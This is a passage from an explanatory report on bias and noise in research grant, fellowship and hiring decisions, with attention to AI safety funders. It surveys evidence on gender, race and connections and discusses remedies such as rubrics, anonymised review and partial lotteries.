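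The likely reason is that judging someone's general calibre leaves more room for stereotypes than judging a specific plan. Other results are consistent with this explanation. Reviewers for the main Dutch research funder rated men higher than women as researchers but did not rate their proposals higher. *Gender differences in grant and personnel award funding rates* reports that, over 15 years of earlier Canadian funding, women's success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than men's for grants and 6.6 points lower for awards to individuals.

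The main objection is that researchers chose which Canadian programme to apply to. The programme for researchers rewarded long records of achievement. If the men who applied had stronger records, reviewers may have judged those records accurately, even if career breaks or earlier discrimination had weakened the women's. The funder would then be passing on unfairness that arose elsewhere.

A gender gap can also appear without any reviewer bias if men and women tend to apply in fields with different success rates. Suppose one field funds 30% of its applicants and another funds 10%, regardless of gender. If 80 of 100 men apply in the first field and 20 in the second, and the numbers are reversed for women, 26% of men and 14% of women get funded. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, which covers 38,250 reviews of Swiss grant proposals, found that women scored lower partly because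 fewer of them worked in highly rated fields such as mathematics and physics.

Larger bodies of evidence mostly show small gender gaps, and some show none. An analysis that combined 21 studies found men about 7% more successful at winning grants and fellowships. *Male applicants are more likely to be awarded fellowships than female applicants* reports small but consistent gaps in Japan that tended to be wider later in researchers' careers. Akst's *No Gender Bias in Peer Review* describes a study of 350,000 manuscripts at 145 journals, which found that women's papers, if anything, fared better. Hagan objected in *Peer Review Study Compromises Response to Gender Bias* that this study left out several factors. Her team had found worse outcomes for women among 108,000 submissions to 13 microbiology journals.

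Experiments on hiring disagree too. In a well-known American study, science faculty rated the same job application lower when it carried a woman's name. *REVERSAL*, written by one of the researchers who later repeated the study, reports that three much larger replications all found a bias against men. *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy* (Ceci and Williams, 2026) argues that people keep repeating claims of bias against women after stronger studies have overturned them. *Gender bias in grant allocation* (Van den Besselaar, Möller and colleagues, 2024) notes that the findings vary with the period, method and size of the study.

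This evidence suggests that judging people is riskier than judging plans, though most of the support for this comes from Canada. That should concern AI safety employers and fellowships, which have to judge people, and grantmakers who back founders before they have much of a plan. The evidence doesn't show that women face a fixed penalty that a funder could correct by adding points.

The gap seems to be larger for race, at least in American health research. Reviewers usually know who the applicants are, and *The leaky pipeline in research grant peer review and funding decisions* lists race among the factors that can influence them. Donna Ginther and colleagues found in 2011 that Black applicants to the US National Institutes of Health were 10 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win a grant, even after allowing for education, training, publications and employer. Later research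 attributed about a fifth of the gap to Black scientists' choice of topics that were funded less often. Whether that part of the gap reflects bias depends on why those topics received less funding.

Nationality is harder to study because it often correlates with language, training and employer prestige. Holst and Hägg (2017) studied applications to the Karolinska Institute, a Swedish medical university, and concluded that reviewers favoured European men (*Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position*). There seems to be no comparable evidence on human reviewers in AI safety. Researchers have tested AI evaluators for demographic bias more directly, since it is easy to give a model the same application under many names.

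### Reputation and connections

Wennerås and Wold's finding that reviewers favoured applicants with connections has held up better than their finding on gender. About one applicant in eight had a tie to a committee member, and the proportion was almost the same for men and women. The council excluded that member from scoring the applicant, but the remaining reviewers still gave connected applicants a bonus equivalent to 67 impact points. Connected applicants had also published more on average, but the estimate adjusts for that. The committee may still have known of strengths that didn't appear in a list of publications.

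Researchers can get around this problem by keeping the work the same and changing the author's name. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) recounts an experiment in which Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted twelve prestigious papers to the journals that had published them, using false names and invented institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors or reviewers recognised three of the papers. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for serious flaws in their methods.

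Some of those papers may have been lucky the first time. If each of the nine had a 50% chance of rejection, roughly as at NeurIPS, eight or more would be rejected only 2% of the time. But the chance of rejection may have been higher at these journals, and Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under their original names for comparison. Their experiment suggests that reputation matters but doesn't show how much.

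Grantmakers have good reason to consider reputation, because some applicants lie. The manager of one small AI safety fund, who received more than 100 applications in 2026, often learned more from looking into the applicant than from reading the application. Anyone can write an application to match a funder's published views, but years of good work are much harder to fake. The manager also recognised that relying on reputation gives well-known people more money than they should get, makes the field insular, and may cause the fund to miss junior researchers and outsiders on whom its money would have had more effect. The manager's ideal applicant was an outsider who had shown an interest in the subject before the fund existed. But few outsiders can show this, because unpaid research takes time and savings.

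Reputation can also turn noise into bias. Suppose two equally good researchers apply for their first grant. One is funded and the other is not, because the first was assigned more favourable reviewers by chance. The winner then has a grant and a year of funded research. A later funder who prefers applicants with track records will favour the winner, and this time a different panel would probably make the same choice.

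The overlap among AI safety funders extends to fellowships and employers. Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS fellowship, is also a Manifund regrantor, sits on the boards of two other organisations in the field and advises several more. He describes AI safety's programmes and job market as "highly elite" and hopes they will open up. MATS hires about 2% of applicants for its operations jobs, many of which he thinks need neither specialist skills nor a deep commitment to the mission. With about 50 applicants for each job, looking for a trusted name is a quick way to shorten the list.

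### The value of an inside reference

The most direct evidence on connections in AI safety comes from MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* Applicants for summer 2026 could name up to two referees. Mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else, a difference of 12.4 percentage points. The next largest difference was 4.1 points, for applicants with a referee who was an academic in AI or machine learning.

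The comparison is somewhat unfair, because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no recorded referee, many of whom left the process early. Among applicants with at least one referee, the difference was 10.7 points. About three-quarters of the people whom mentors ranked had no inside referee, so having one was an advantage but not a requirement.

These figures can't show whether mentors were biased. If applicants with an inside referee were almost three times as likely to be strong, because AI safety organisations had already selected and trained them, then mentors who judged ability perfectly and ignored the referees would have produced roughly these results. The results would look the same if both groups were equally strong and mentors trusted people from their own circle. Mentors could also have learned something true and useful from the references. *Field Experiments in the Science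 of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of 52 published experiments, describes the general problem that an applicant's training, employer, network and past publications come as a bundle, so reviewers don't respond to any one of them in isolation.

In the previous MATS cohort, mentors gave the 32 fellows with an inside referee an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 and the other 54 an average of 7.31, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* If selectors had accepted weaker people because of their referees, the fellows with inside referees should have performed worse. The ratings therefore count somewhat against pure favouritism, although the groups were small and mentors may also have rated people from familiar organisations more generously.

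A group can also have a higher average rating even if selectors held it to a lower standard. Suppose three fellows with inside referees deserve ratings of 9, 9 and 6, and three without deserve 7.5 each. The first group has the higher average, 8, but its weakest member was accepted with a 6, while nobody in the second group was accepted below 7.5. Comparing only the people who barely got in would be a better test, but MATS has too few of them.

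In the same data, the 40 fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, half a point below the rest. Applicants with such referees nevertheless did better in the next cohort's selection. This could be chance, but it is what one would expect if selectors gave prestigious academic referees too much weight.

MATS recommends showing mentors more prominently which applicants have an inside referee, but its results give little support for this. Among 59 fellows with complete data, the central reviewers' scores explained 18.3% of the variation in later ratings, and adding whether they had an inside referee explained no more. The reviewers had apparently already taken into account whatever the referee's affiliation indicated about performance. Highlighting it could therefore credit connected applicants twice for the same strength.

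### Unusual ideas

Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues tested how reviewers treat novelty in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They asked 142 medical researchers to score 15 proposals each from a pool of 150. They removed the applicants' names and assigned the proposals at random, so neither reputation nor the choice of reviewer could explain the results. To measure novelty, they counted the pairs of keywords in each proposal that had never appeared together in earlier research.

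Highly novel proposals received lower scores, possibly because reviewers didn't understand them. Separately, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, perhaps because specialists notice more problems. A funder who sends familiar proposals to specialists and unusual ones to generalists therefore can't compare the scores directly. Specialists' lower scores may also partly offset any favour that reviewers show towards their own field.

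The experiment couldn't show that the novel proposals deserved higher scores, because nobody knew how the research would turn out. New combinations of ideas may fail more often, and reviewers who give a single score may think mostly about the risk of failure, even when the funder practises hits-based giving.

People in AI safety disagree about what the risk is, so evaluators will inevitably favour some ideas. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* accuses Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of relying on visible signs of quality, such as credentials, and missing strange but valuable work. The review argues that the funder spends too much on interpretability, model testing and academics whose methods won't work on an AI far more capable than people. It proposes hiring evaluators who can judge conceptual research on its technical merits.

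Open Philanthropy's 2025 call set a higher bar for conceptual work, so the preference was at least partly deliberate, but the reason for it is disputed. Its staff may have understood this research and judged experiments on current models more useful, in which case they were applying a priority. But if they marked it down because they couldn't tell good theory from bad, a strong theorist had a worse chance than an equally strong experimenter. A public list of grants can't show which reason applied.

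The critic's own ratings have the same weakness. The review praises SFF for funding most of the work the critic thinks is useful, and criticises funders whose grants fit the critic's view of the risk less well. The critic also discloses that some of these funders have supported the critic's friends and projects.

Some of the sharpest disputes are about capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. In the same review, the critic objected that Manifund gave a grantmaking budget to someone who had co-founded a company to automate the economy. A Manifund representative replied that people should judge regrantors by their grants, and that this one hadn't made any yet. Manifund also said it was less pessimistic about AI than the critic and had helped PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, with fiscal sponsorship. The critic suspected that some priorities in the UK government's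 Alignment Project also amounted to capabilities research.

Most useful safety research, like the early work on human feedback, probably also helps capabilities a little. Some researchers therefore think a funder who rejected all such work would fund almost nothing useful. Others would put the burden of proof on the researcher, because a mistake could bring dangerous systems closer.

People also dispute how funders choose policy work. One former head of an advocacy group counted about four people with academic backgrounds for every political advocate on the major funders' AI safety teams. He argued that this is why the funders pay for research papers instead of people who can get laws passed. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, but his explanation is plausible because people more easily recognise good work when it is the kind they used to do.

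A funder is entitled to its priorities, and rejecting work outside them isn't biased in the sense used here, because they are part of what the funder means by merit. Evaluators are biased when they apply different standards to ideas that fit those priorities equally well. Suppose a funder invites both experimental and theoretical work, and two proposals are equally vague about how they would reduce risk. If the evaluator assumes the experimenter will work it out later but rejects the theorist for the same gap, the theorist has lost for a reason unrelated to the funder's aims. An unstated priority may be legitimate too, but it wastes the time of applicants who never had a chance.

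MATS mentors were more likely to rank applicants whose views on AI risk matched MATS's own. MATS asked summer 2026 applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely their answers matched its reference order. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the best-matching fifth and 3.8% in the worst-matching fifth, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* The score predicted which applicants mentors would rank with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the number of kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses or research programmes, that an applicant had taken part in.

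MATS attributes most of this pattern to its earlier screening. But the AUC was still 0.61 among applicants on the empirical track who reached the mentors, so the preference continued at that stage. Applicants who had studied the subject carefully may have been more likely to match the reference order, in which case the score partly measured knowledge. But someone who had thought hard about the risks and reached a different conclusion would lose as many points as someone who had guessed. MATS could distinguish these two applicants by asking them to explain their order and giving credit for the reasoning, though that would take longer to assess.

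### Who gets as far as applying?

AI safety organisations rarely publish data on who applies to them, but the small fund mentioned above did. About 85% of its applicants were men. By region, 43% came from North America, 14% from Europe, 9% each from East Asia and South Asia, 8% from sub-Saharan Africa, 6% from the Middle East and North Africa, and one person from Latin America. These figures are approximate because an AI model inferred gender and region from the applications and could not do so for everyone.

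These shares don't show that the fund was biased. It might have treated everyone equally and still attracted few women because few work in the subject or few heard about the fund. Testing for bias in its decisions would require success rates for each group and an independent measure of application quality. Even equal success rates wouldn't prove fairness, because if only the most confident or best-prepared outsiders applied, they would be stronger on average and should succeed more often.

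Some strong candidates never apply because they don't have time for long forms and unpaid tests, and short deadlines exclude more of them. Quick funding rounds help researchers who need an answer soon, but they favour people who already have a proposal ready or hear about the round from a friend.

Most of the field's literature and applications are in English, so a good researcher who writes awkward English may look less competent than a fluent one with a weaker idea. Asking an AI model to polish the text can backfire. The small fund's manager counted obviously AI-written text against applicants, but regretted that this would sometimes hurt people who weren't fluent.

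Location can exclude people who have already shown they are good enough. In the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS fellows did their main research phase in Berkeley, where they also met mentors, collaborators and the local AI safety community. Someone who couldn't get a visa or leave their family for several months would miss out on those contacts as well as the fellowship. This could widen the gap in references, because the easiest way to get a referee from an AI safety organisation is to have worked near one. When MATS asked fellows from that programme what still stood in the way of a career in AI safety, they most often named their publication record and funding, both of which are easier to get from inside the field.

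Little has been published on how many good applicants each of these barriers excludes, but small losses add up. Suppose that cost, timing, language and location each stop one in five of the strong researchers who remain. Only 41% of them would get through all four. The other 59% would never apply, so they would not appear in rejection statistics, and even an evaluator who scored every application perfectly would not know about them.

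## Which changes to the process make judgements more consistent or fairer?

Better scoring can't help researchers who never apply. Funders and employers have several ways to improve how they judge the applications they do receive. Science funders, journals and ordinary employers have tried most of these more than AI safety organisations have. Some reduce noise and others reduce bias, so a change that makes decisions more consistent may leave them just as unfair.

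### Averaging more reviewers

The simplest way to reduce noise is to ask more people. If a single reviewer's score has a reliability of *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* independent reviewers:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

When the reliability of a single reviewer's score, *r*, is 0.3, the reliability of the average score is 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56, with three reviewers and 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81, with ten. Going from one reviewer to three therefore improves reliability about as much as going from three to ten.

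Real reviewers seem to follow this pattern. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on research funding, reports in *A year in metascience (2025)* that the consistency of scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Given 0.4 for three reviewers, the formula implies 0.18 for one and 0.67 for nine.

Adding reviewers takes a lot of time. At half an hour per review, the 800 applications to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project would take 1,200 hours with three reviewers each and 4,000 hours with ten. Distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals, is one way to find those hours. The Metascience Unit found it 53% to 65% faster than the usual process, and UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is expanding it from October 2026. But in a survey of applicants reported in Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age*, 66%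 disagreed that it would find appropriate reviewers for their application. In AI safety, many applicants would also be reviewing friends or direct rivals.

Averaging reviewers' scores partly cancels their independent errors, but it doesn't remove an error that every reviewer makes. Suppose an outsider's proposal is really half a point better than an insider's, and each reviewer's score for each proposal has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows how often the outsider's average score is higher, first with unbiased reviewers and then with reviewers who all take a point off outsiders' proposals.

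| Reviewers | Outsider wins, no bias | Outsider wins, shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% |

When reviewers share a bias towards the wrong choice, adding more of them makes that choice more likely. A funder that adds reviewers from the same small circle may therefore make more consistent decisions but fund fewer outsiders.

### Scoring before talking

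The formula assumes that reviewers judge independently. A funder can achieve this by asking each reviewer to read the application and submit a score before seeing anyone else's. This adds almost no work if they were all going to read it anyway.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before it. In a separate study of many panels, discussion moved about one in ten applications across a likely funding line, more often down than up. Groups also tend to give disproportionate weight to one reviewer's negative information.

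Discussion can still reveal a fatal flaw that only one person noticed. A funder can keep that benefit by recording scores before and after the meeting, along with a reason for each change. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) hides panel members' votes until everyone has voted. This stops people from copying a senior colleague's vote, though they may already have heard the colleague's opinion.

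AI safety funders could make more use of independent scoring. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, for example, managers could score each application before they read the principal investigator's assessment, then revise their scores afterwards. This would require them to read the application more carefully than they may do now.

### Rubrics, training and calibration

Two reviewers may give a proposal 5 and 7 while holding the same opinion of it, because they use the numbers differently. A rubric with described levels tells them what each number means. For a safety proposal's theory of change, it might look like this:

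| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Names a risk from AI but gives no reason to think the work would reduce it |
| 3 | Explains how the results could reduce the risk but leaves out an important step, such as who would use them |
| 5 | Explains every step, names likely users and states what result would show that the approach had failed |

Much of the evidence comes from education. In 2007, Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they are specific to the task and come with examples or training.

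A numerical scale is not enough to make judgements consistent. SNSF introduced a nine-point scale running from poor to outstanding, and its *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024) analysed almost 40,000 votes and found that 55% were a 7, 8 or 9. The panels had often removed the weakest proposals already, so many high scores were probably deserved. But one panel member described starting at 5, another found very low scores offensive, and several didn't know how much weight to give each criterion.

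A rubric can also make evaluators reward whatever is easy to score. Publications and a detailed timeline are easier to check than the importance of a new question. A theorist with no deliverables for the first year could lose points for this on three separate criteria. To limit these problems, a funder can use few criteria, ask for a separate overall judgement and leave space for merits that the rubric misses. In AI safety, MATS has used rubrics with a language model, and the Alignment Project publishes criteria without weights.

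Training teaches reviewers to use a scoring scale in the same way. David Sattler and colleagues (2015) showed some American public health professors a short video about the National Institutes of Health's scoring scale. Those who watched it scored more accurately and agreed with each other more than those who didn't, and this was also true of experienced reviewers. Training seems less effective at teaching people to find flaws. In a randomised trial at the *BMJ*, Sara Schroter and colleagues (2004) found that short training packages only slightly improved the quality of reviews.

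In a calibration exercise, reviewers score the same few past applications and discuss where they differ. Six reviewers who spend half an hour on each of five applications need 15 hours in total, plus time for a meeting. A funder that records who gave each score can also correct the scores by subtracting each reviewer's average. This correction would have made little difference in the Norwegian data. It is more useful when each applicant has a single reviewer, provided the reviewers received applications of similar quality.

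### Structured interviews

Structured interviews reduce noise and leave less room for bias because every applicant gets the same questions. In free-form conversations, interviewers collect different information about each applicant and may favour people who share their background. Structured interviews are also among the better predictors of job performance. Interviewers should score each answer against a description of each score level before they discuss the applicant with each other.

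An AI safety employer could ask every applicant what they would do if a promising experiment failed to replicate. A high score might require several possible explanations and a test that could distinguish between them using few resources. Writing the questions takes a few hours, and the employer has less freedom to explore an unusual career, though it can add standard follow-up questions. Applicants may also share the questions with friends, which would favour people with contacts, so employers need to change them regularly. It is unclear how many AI safety employers interview this way.

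### Hiding applicants' names

Anonymised review is meant to reduce bias about who the applicant is. In the best-known test, at the web search and data mining conference WSDM 2017, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin had four committee members review each paper, two who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Compared with reviewers who couldn't see the names, those who could had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper by a famous author, 1.58 times for a paper from a top university and 2.10 times for one from a top company. If a reviewer who couldn't see the names had a 20% chance of recommending a paper, 1.63 times the odds would mean a 29% chance, and 2.10 times would mean 34%.

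Both groups judged the same papers, so the difference can't be due to famous authors writing stronger ones. A finished paper contains most of what a reviewer needs, so knowing that the author is famous should add little useful information, though the experiment doesn't prove that the reviewers who didn't see names were right.

For over a decade, men's requests for observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope had succeeded more often than women's. In 2018 the telescope's managers made proposals anonymous, requiring applicants to remove their names and write about their earlier work as if it were someone else's. In that round, women won time with 12 of 138 proposals (8.7%) and men with 28 of 351 (8.0%). Women would have won 11 at the men's success rate, so that round alone can't show that anonymity closed the gap.

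Hubble's panels first ranked proposals on their science. They then saw a statement of each team's expertise and could reject a team that seemed unable to do the work, but they couldn't move a proposal up because its team was famous. An AI safety funder could do the same, which would answer much of the objection that anonymity hides useful evidence. A track record may show whether someone finishes projects, reports failures honestly and handles dangerous results with care, and the funder could still reject a proposal if that record made the grant look too risky.

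Anonymity works less well when applicants are easy to recognise. Someone who proposes to extend a little-known method is often its inventor, and in a field as small as AI safety a reviewer will often guess who the applicant is. Reviewers may also look for information that the funder has removed. SNSF replaced the publication list in its standard CV with descriptions of achievements, but many panel members still looked for the list. Only 34% of them thought the new format was better than a traditional CV at drawing attention away from publication metrics.

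Anonymity doesn't protect unusual ideas, since reviewers gave novel medical proposals lower scores even when they didn't know who had written them. AI safety grantmakers rarely seem to anonymise applications, and doing so would be difficult for those who back founders. Employers and fellowships could start by anonymising written tests, where knowing the applicant's name adds little.

### Partial lotteries

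In a **partial lottery**, a funder draws at random among proposals judged too close to rank. It usually funds the best proposals and rejects the weakest without a draw. If scores have a reliability of 0.5 and two proposals' scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the higher-scoring proposal is better only about 53% of the time. A panel could spend an hour choosing between them and do little better than a random draw.

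SNSF tested lotteries in a fellowship scheme from 2018 to 2020 and has allowed them in all its schemes since 2021, according to its *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. SNSF uses a statistical model from Heyard et al. (2021) that gives each proposal a range of plausible ranks instead of a single rank. It may draw lots among proposals whose range crosses the funding line.

The consultants found that an average of 6% of submitted proposals entered a draw, although panel members had complained that SNSF was leaving a quarter to a third of decisions to chance. The share varied a lot between panels. In one, 57% of proposals had average scores within half a point of the funding line, and 29% of the proposals the panel discussed went into the draw. The consultants also found that nearly every proposal funded outright under the model would have won under a simple ranking by average score, so the lottery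 affected only proposals in the middle of the ranking.

The British Academy uses chance much more. Its Fellows check whether applications for small research grants, worth up to £10,000, are good enough. About 60% pass, and the Academy picks the winners from those at random. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) compares applicants and winners before and after the Academy introduced this lottery in 2022.

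| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per round | About 600 | Over 1,100 in the latest round |
| Asian or Asian British share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British share of awards | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British share of applications | 3% | 4% |
| Black or Black British share of awards | 2% | 3% |

The Asian share of awards was two points below the share of applications before and after. On these figures, winners became more diverse mainly because applicants did. Figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) suggest that selection changed as well. The non-white share rose from 25% to 35% of applications and from 19% to 34% of awards, but these figures cover an earlier set of rounds and use different categories.

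The mix of applicants might have changed without the lottery, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme with two Academy fellowships as controls. They estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the Academy. If the number of grants had stayed the same, a rise from 600 to 1,100 applicants would have cut the average applicant's chance by almost half. Nobody yet knows whether the research is better or worse, and the Academy has extended the trial to 2028 partly to find out.

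A lottery can't remove bias that arises before the draw. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) funds its top-rated proposals and draws lots in the next band. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) reports success rates about 2 percentage points lower for women than for men, 9 points lower for applicants from ethnic minorities than for white applicants, and 7 points lower for disabled applicants than for others. A more typical draw would have produced gaps of about 4, 12 and 8 points, so the reported gaps were smaller partly by chance. Even a draw among all the fundable proposals would have changed the gaps little, because they came mostly from the ratings.

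A German funder held the draw at the start, choosing at random who could submit a full application. Huxiu's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a report in *Nature*, says that women's share of awards rose from 38% to about 47% and that the estimated cost of review fell by 68%. Drawing first saves the most time, but it rejects strong and weak ideas alike before anyone has read them.

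In the usual design, a small change to one review can also greatly change an applicant's chance of selection, a further weakness that *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) calls instability. Suppose a funder has two grants, gives one to the top proposal and draws lots between the next two for the other. If one reviewer raises the fourth proposal's score by a point, that proposal may join the draw. Its chance then rises from zero to a third, and its rivals' chances fall from a half to a third. In data from SNSF and two machine-learning conferences, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

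They propose that chances rise steadily with the score:

chance of selection = *w* × score + *b*, but never below 0 or above 1

The funder chooses the slope *w*, and *b* is set so that the chances add up to the number of grants. For example, if four proposals with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 compete for two grants and the slope is 2, then *b* is −0.6 and the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. If the second proposal's score rises to 0.5, *b* becomes −0.7 and the chances become 0%, 30%, 70% and 100%. With a steeper slope, the same change in score would change the chances more.

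Critics of partial lotteries argue that funders will struggle to defend allocating public money by chance, and that a draw ignores experts' judgement of how well a project fits with existing knowledge. The second objection is weak if experts have already applied that judgement and still can't separate the proposals. It is stronger in AI safety, where a proposal can get a middling score because one reviewer thinks it excellent and another thinks it dangerous. A funder should settle that disagreement before any draw. No major AI safety funder appears to use a partial lottery, although it would save grantmakers' time.

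### Does averaging sink unusual proposals?

Averaging reviewers' scores can hide one reviewer's strong support for a proposal. Among 239 rejected proposals in one set of Swiss data, 22% had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. Some funders therefore consider a "golden ticket", which lets a reviewer get one proposal funded even if the rest of the panel would reject it. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used golden tickets since 2017.

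Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang used several rules to pick which papers the conference would have added if it had accepted 10% more each year, then compared how often other researchers cited them over about two years. Papers with the best average scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers drawn by lottery. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer ranked about the same as the lottery papers, 1.1 points lower. The difference between picking by average score and picking by enthusiastic reviewer was 7.75 points (95% confidence interval 4.35 to 11.09).

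This is evidence against trusting a single high score, but it doesn't settle whether golden tickets work. Reviewers at ICLR could give high scores freely, while someone with one ticket would have to choose carefully and might know something the scores don't show. Wang could find citations for only 70% of the rejected papers. The study also measured average success, while golden tickets are meant to catch rare breakthroughs.

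At the American energy research agency ARPA-E, programme directors who chose projects themselves preferred proposals that divided reviewers, and this did not significantly reduce short-term performance. Discretion may work better when the person using it has read the arguments and has limited money to spend. The S-process is closer to this arrangement, since its recommenders also have to choose between projects.

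### Many independent funders

A field can also protect unusual ideas by having several funders. In the merit-plus-error model, a funder that supports 7.5% of proposals, and whose judgements have a reliability of 0.5, funds only 44% of the proposals that are truly in the top 7.5%. If three such funders judge independently, 79% of those top proposals receive funding from at least one of them.

Part of the gain comes from making more grants, because the three funders together support about 17% of all proposals. A single funder that averaged three independent reviews and also supported 17% would do even better, funding about 87% of the true top group. So if noise is the only problem, funders should pool their reviews instead of deciding separately.

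The case for separate funders is stronger when they have different values or biases. Suppose one funder undervalues theory. Pooling its scores with the others' would still hurt theorists, while a separate funder with different views could support them. However, with separate funders, applicants have to write more applications, and a harmful project has more chances to get funded. A common application form would reduce the extra writing if each funder kept its own evaluators, and funders could warn each other about harm without sharing scores.

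### Feedback, appeals and second looks

Feedback lets applicants correct factual mistakes and improve their next proposal. Almost 30% of surveyed SNSF applicants were dissatisfied with how the SNSF explained its funding decision. This rose to 48% among the roughly 50 people who had applied more than four times since 2022. One applicant understood why the panel had rejected the proposal but not why it disagreed with the outside reviewers. The consultants suggested letting applicants reply to reviews before the decision or, as a less demanding option, telling them which reviews the panel agreed with.

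Letting applicants reply to reviews may save a proposal whose method a reviewer misread, but author responses at NeurIPS did little to make the two committees agree. AI safety funders vary in how much feedback they give. A busy grantmaker could at least take a few seconds to tick the main reason for rejection, such as "outside our priorities" or "plan unclear", so that the applicant can judge whether to try again.

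Appeals help most when a reviewer made a factual error or had an undisclosed conflict of interest. Appeals that only dispute a reviewer's judgement mostly reward confident people who know they can complain. Extra reviews initiated by the funder are fairer. Suppose 100 proposals get two reviews each, and the 20 closest to the funding line get three more. This takes 260 reviews, compared with 500 if every proposal got five. If a single review has a reliability of 0.3, the reliability of the average score for those 20 proposals rises from about 0.46 to 0.68. However, a strong proposal that both initial reviewers scored far too low would still be rejected.

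### Seeking out projects and people

Every remedy so far treats the pool of applications as fixed. To submit a strong proposal, an applicant must spot a gap in the field, design a project and be the right person to run it. Suppose 20 of 100 people have a good idea and 20 could run a project well. If the two abilities are unrelated, only four people have both, and a funder that waits for complete proposals misses the other 16 ideas and 16 project leaders.

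Active grantmakers look for gaps themselves and match people to ideas. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, accepts project proposals from people who don't want to lead them. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for shorter ideas, and it helps find funders and a leader. Atlas Computing wants to employ people full time to find and plan neglected projects. Coefficient Giving already finds most of its own grants. MATS also seeks out mentors. The job advertised in its *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) includes headhunting them, collecting opinions from a committee and advisers, and checking how earlier fellows rated returning mentors and what became of those fellows.

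Grantmakers who help design a project and then look for someone to lead it can reach people who would never apply. But this takes many hours per grant and may increase bias, because grantmakers tend to think first of people they know. They may also become attached to the project. Publishing the plan and inviting anyone to apply to lead it would widen the search, and a colleague who played no part in the design could judge the applicants with a short work test.

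### A cheap audit for a small funder

A funder can't know which of these changes it needs until it measures its own errors. One that receives 200 applications a year and funds 20 could run an audit in about 90 hours.

| Step | What the funder does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Blind re-review | Draws 10 funded and 30 rejected applications at random, and gives each to a new reviewer who doesn't know the first score or the decision | 40 hours, at one hour each |
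| Second look at near misses | Asks two more people to score the 10 rejected applications closest to the funding line | 20 hours |
| Follow-up | Checks what all 20 funded and 40 rejected applicants have done after one and two years | 30 hours, at 15 minutes per check |

Suppose the new reviewers would fund five of the 10 funded applications and two of the 30 rejected ones. Across all 200 applications, that would mean funding 10 of the 20 that received grants and 12 of the 180 that were rejected, so about half the grants would change. This estimate is rough because the sample includes only 30 rejected applications, and the true number of reversed rejections could be anywhere from one or two to about 40. The funder should repeat the audit every year or combine its results with those of similar funders.

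Some of the new reviewers should come from outside the funder's usual circle, so that the audit might also reveal bias that its usual reviewers share. The funder could also show applicants' names to only half of the new reviewers, as WSDM did, though a sample this small would reveal only a very large effect.

None of this has to delay a decision. Stafford (2026) of the Research on Research Institute describes a similar "shadow experiment", led by UKRI, that tests whether staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. Their predictions do not affect the results. An AI safety funder could record its first impressions and later check whether a full investigation changed them. Stafford (2025) recommends choosing the main outcome and the analysis in advance and publishing the result whatever it is, which stops a funder from picking the most flattering measure.

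The follow-up is the hardest part to interpret, because funded applicants had money and the others may not have had any. If a rejected applicant does excellent work with another funder's support, the rejection was probably a mistake. But the funder learns very little if a rejected applicant leaves the field, because the rejection may be the reason. The fairest comparison is between applicants just above and just below the funding line, especially if the funder drew lots to choose among them. With a lottery, the two groups differ only by chance and the grant.

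## How well do AI systems judge proposals and applicants?

Second opinions, blind re-reviews and follow-ups all take evaluators' time, which AI safety funders lack. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to research funders have also risen, with increases ranging from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The institute's researchers think a significant part of this rise comes from people using AI to write applications. Several funders are now testing whether AI can also do some of the evaluation.

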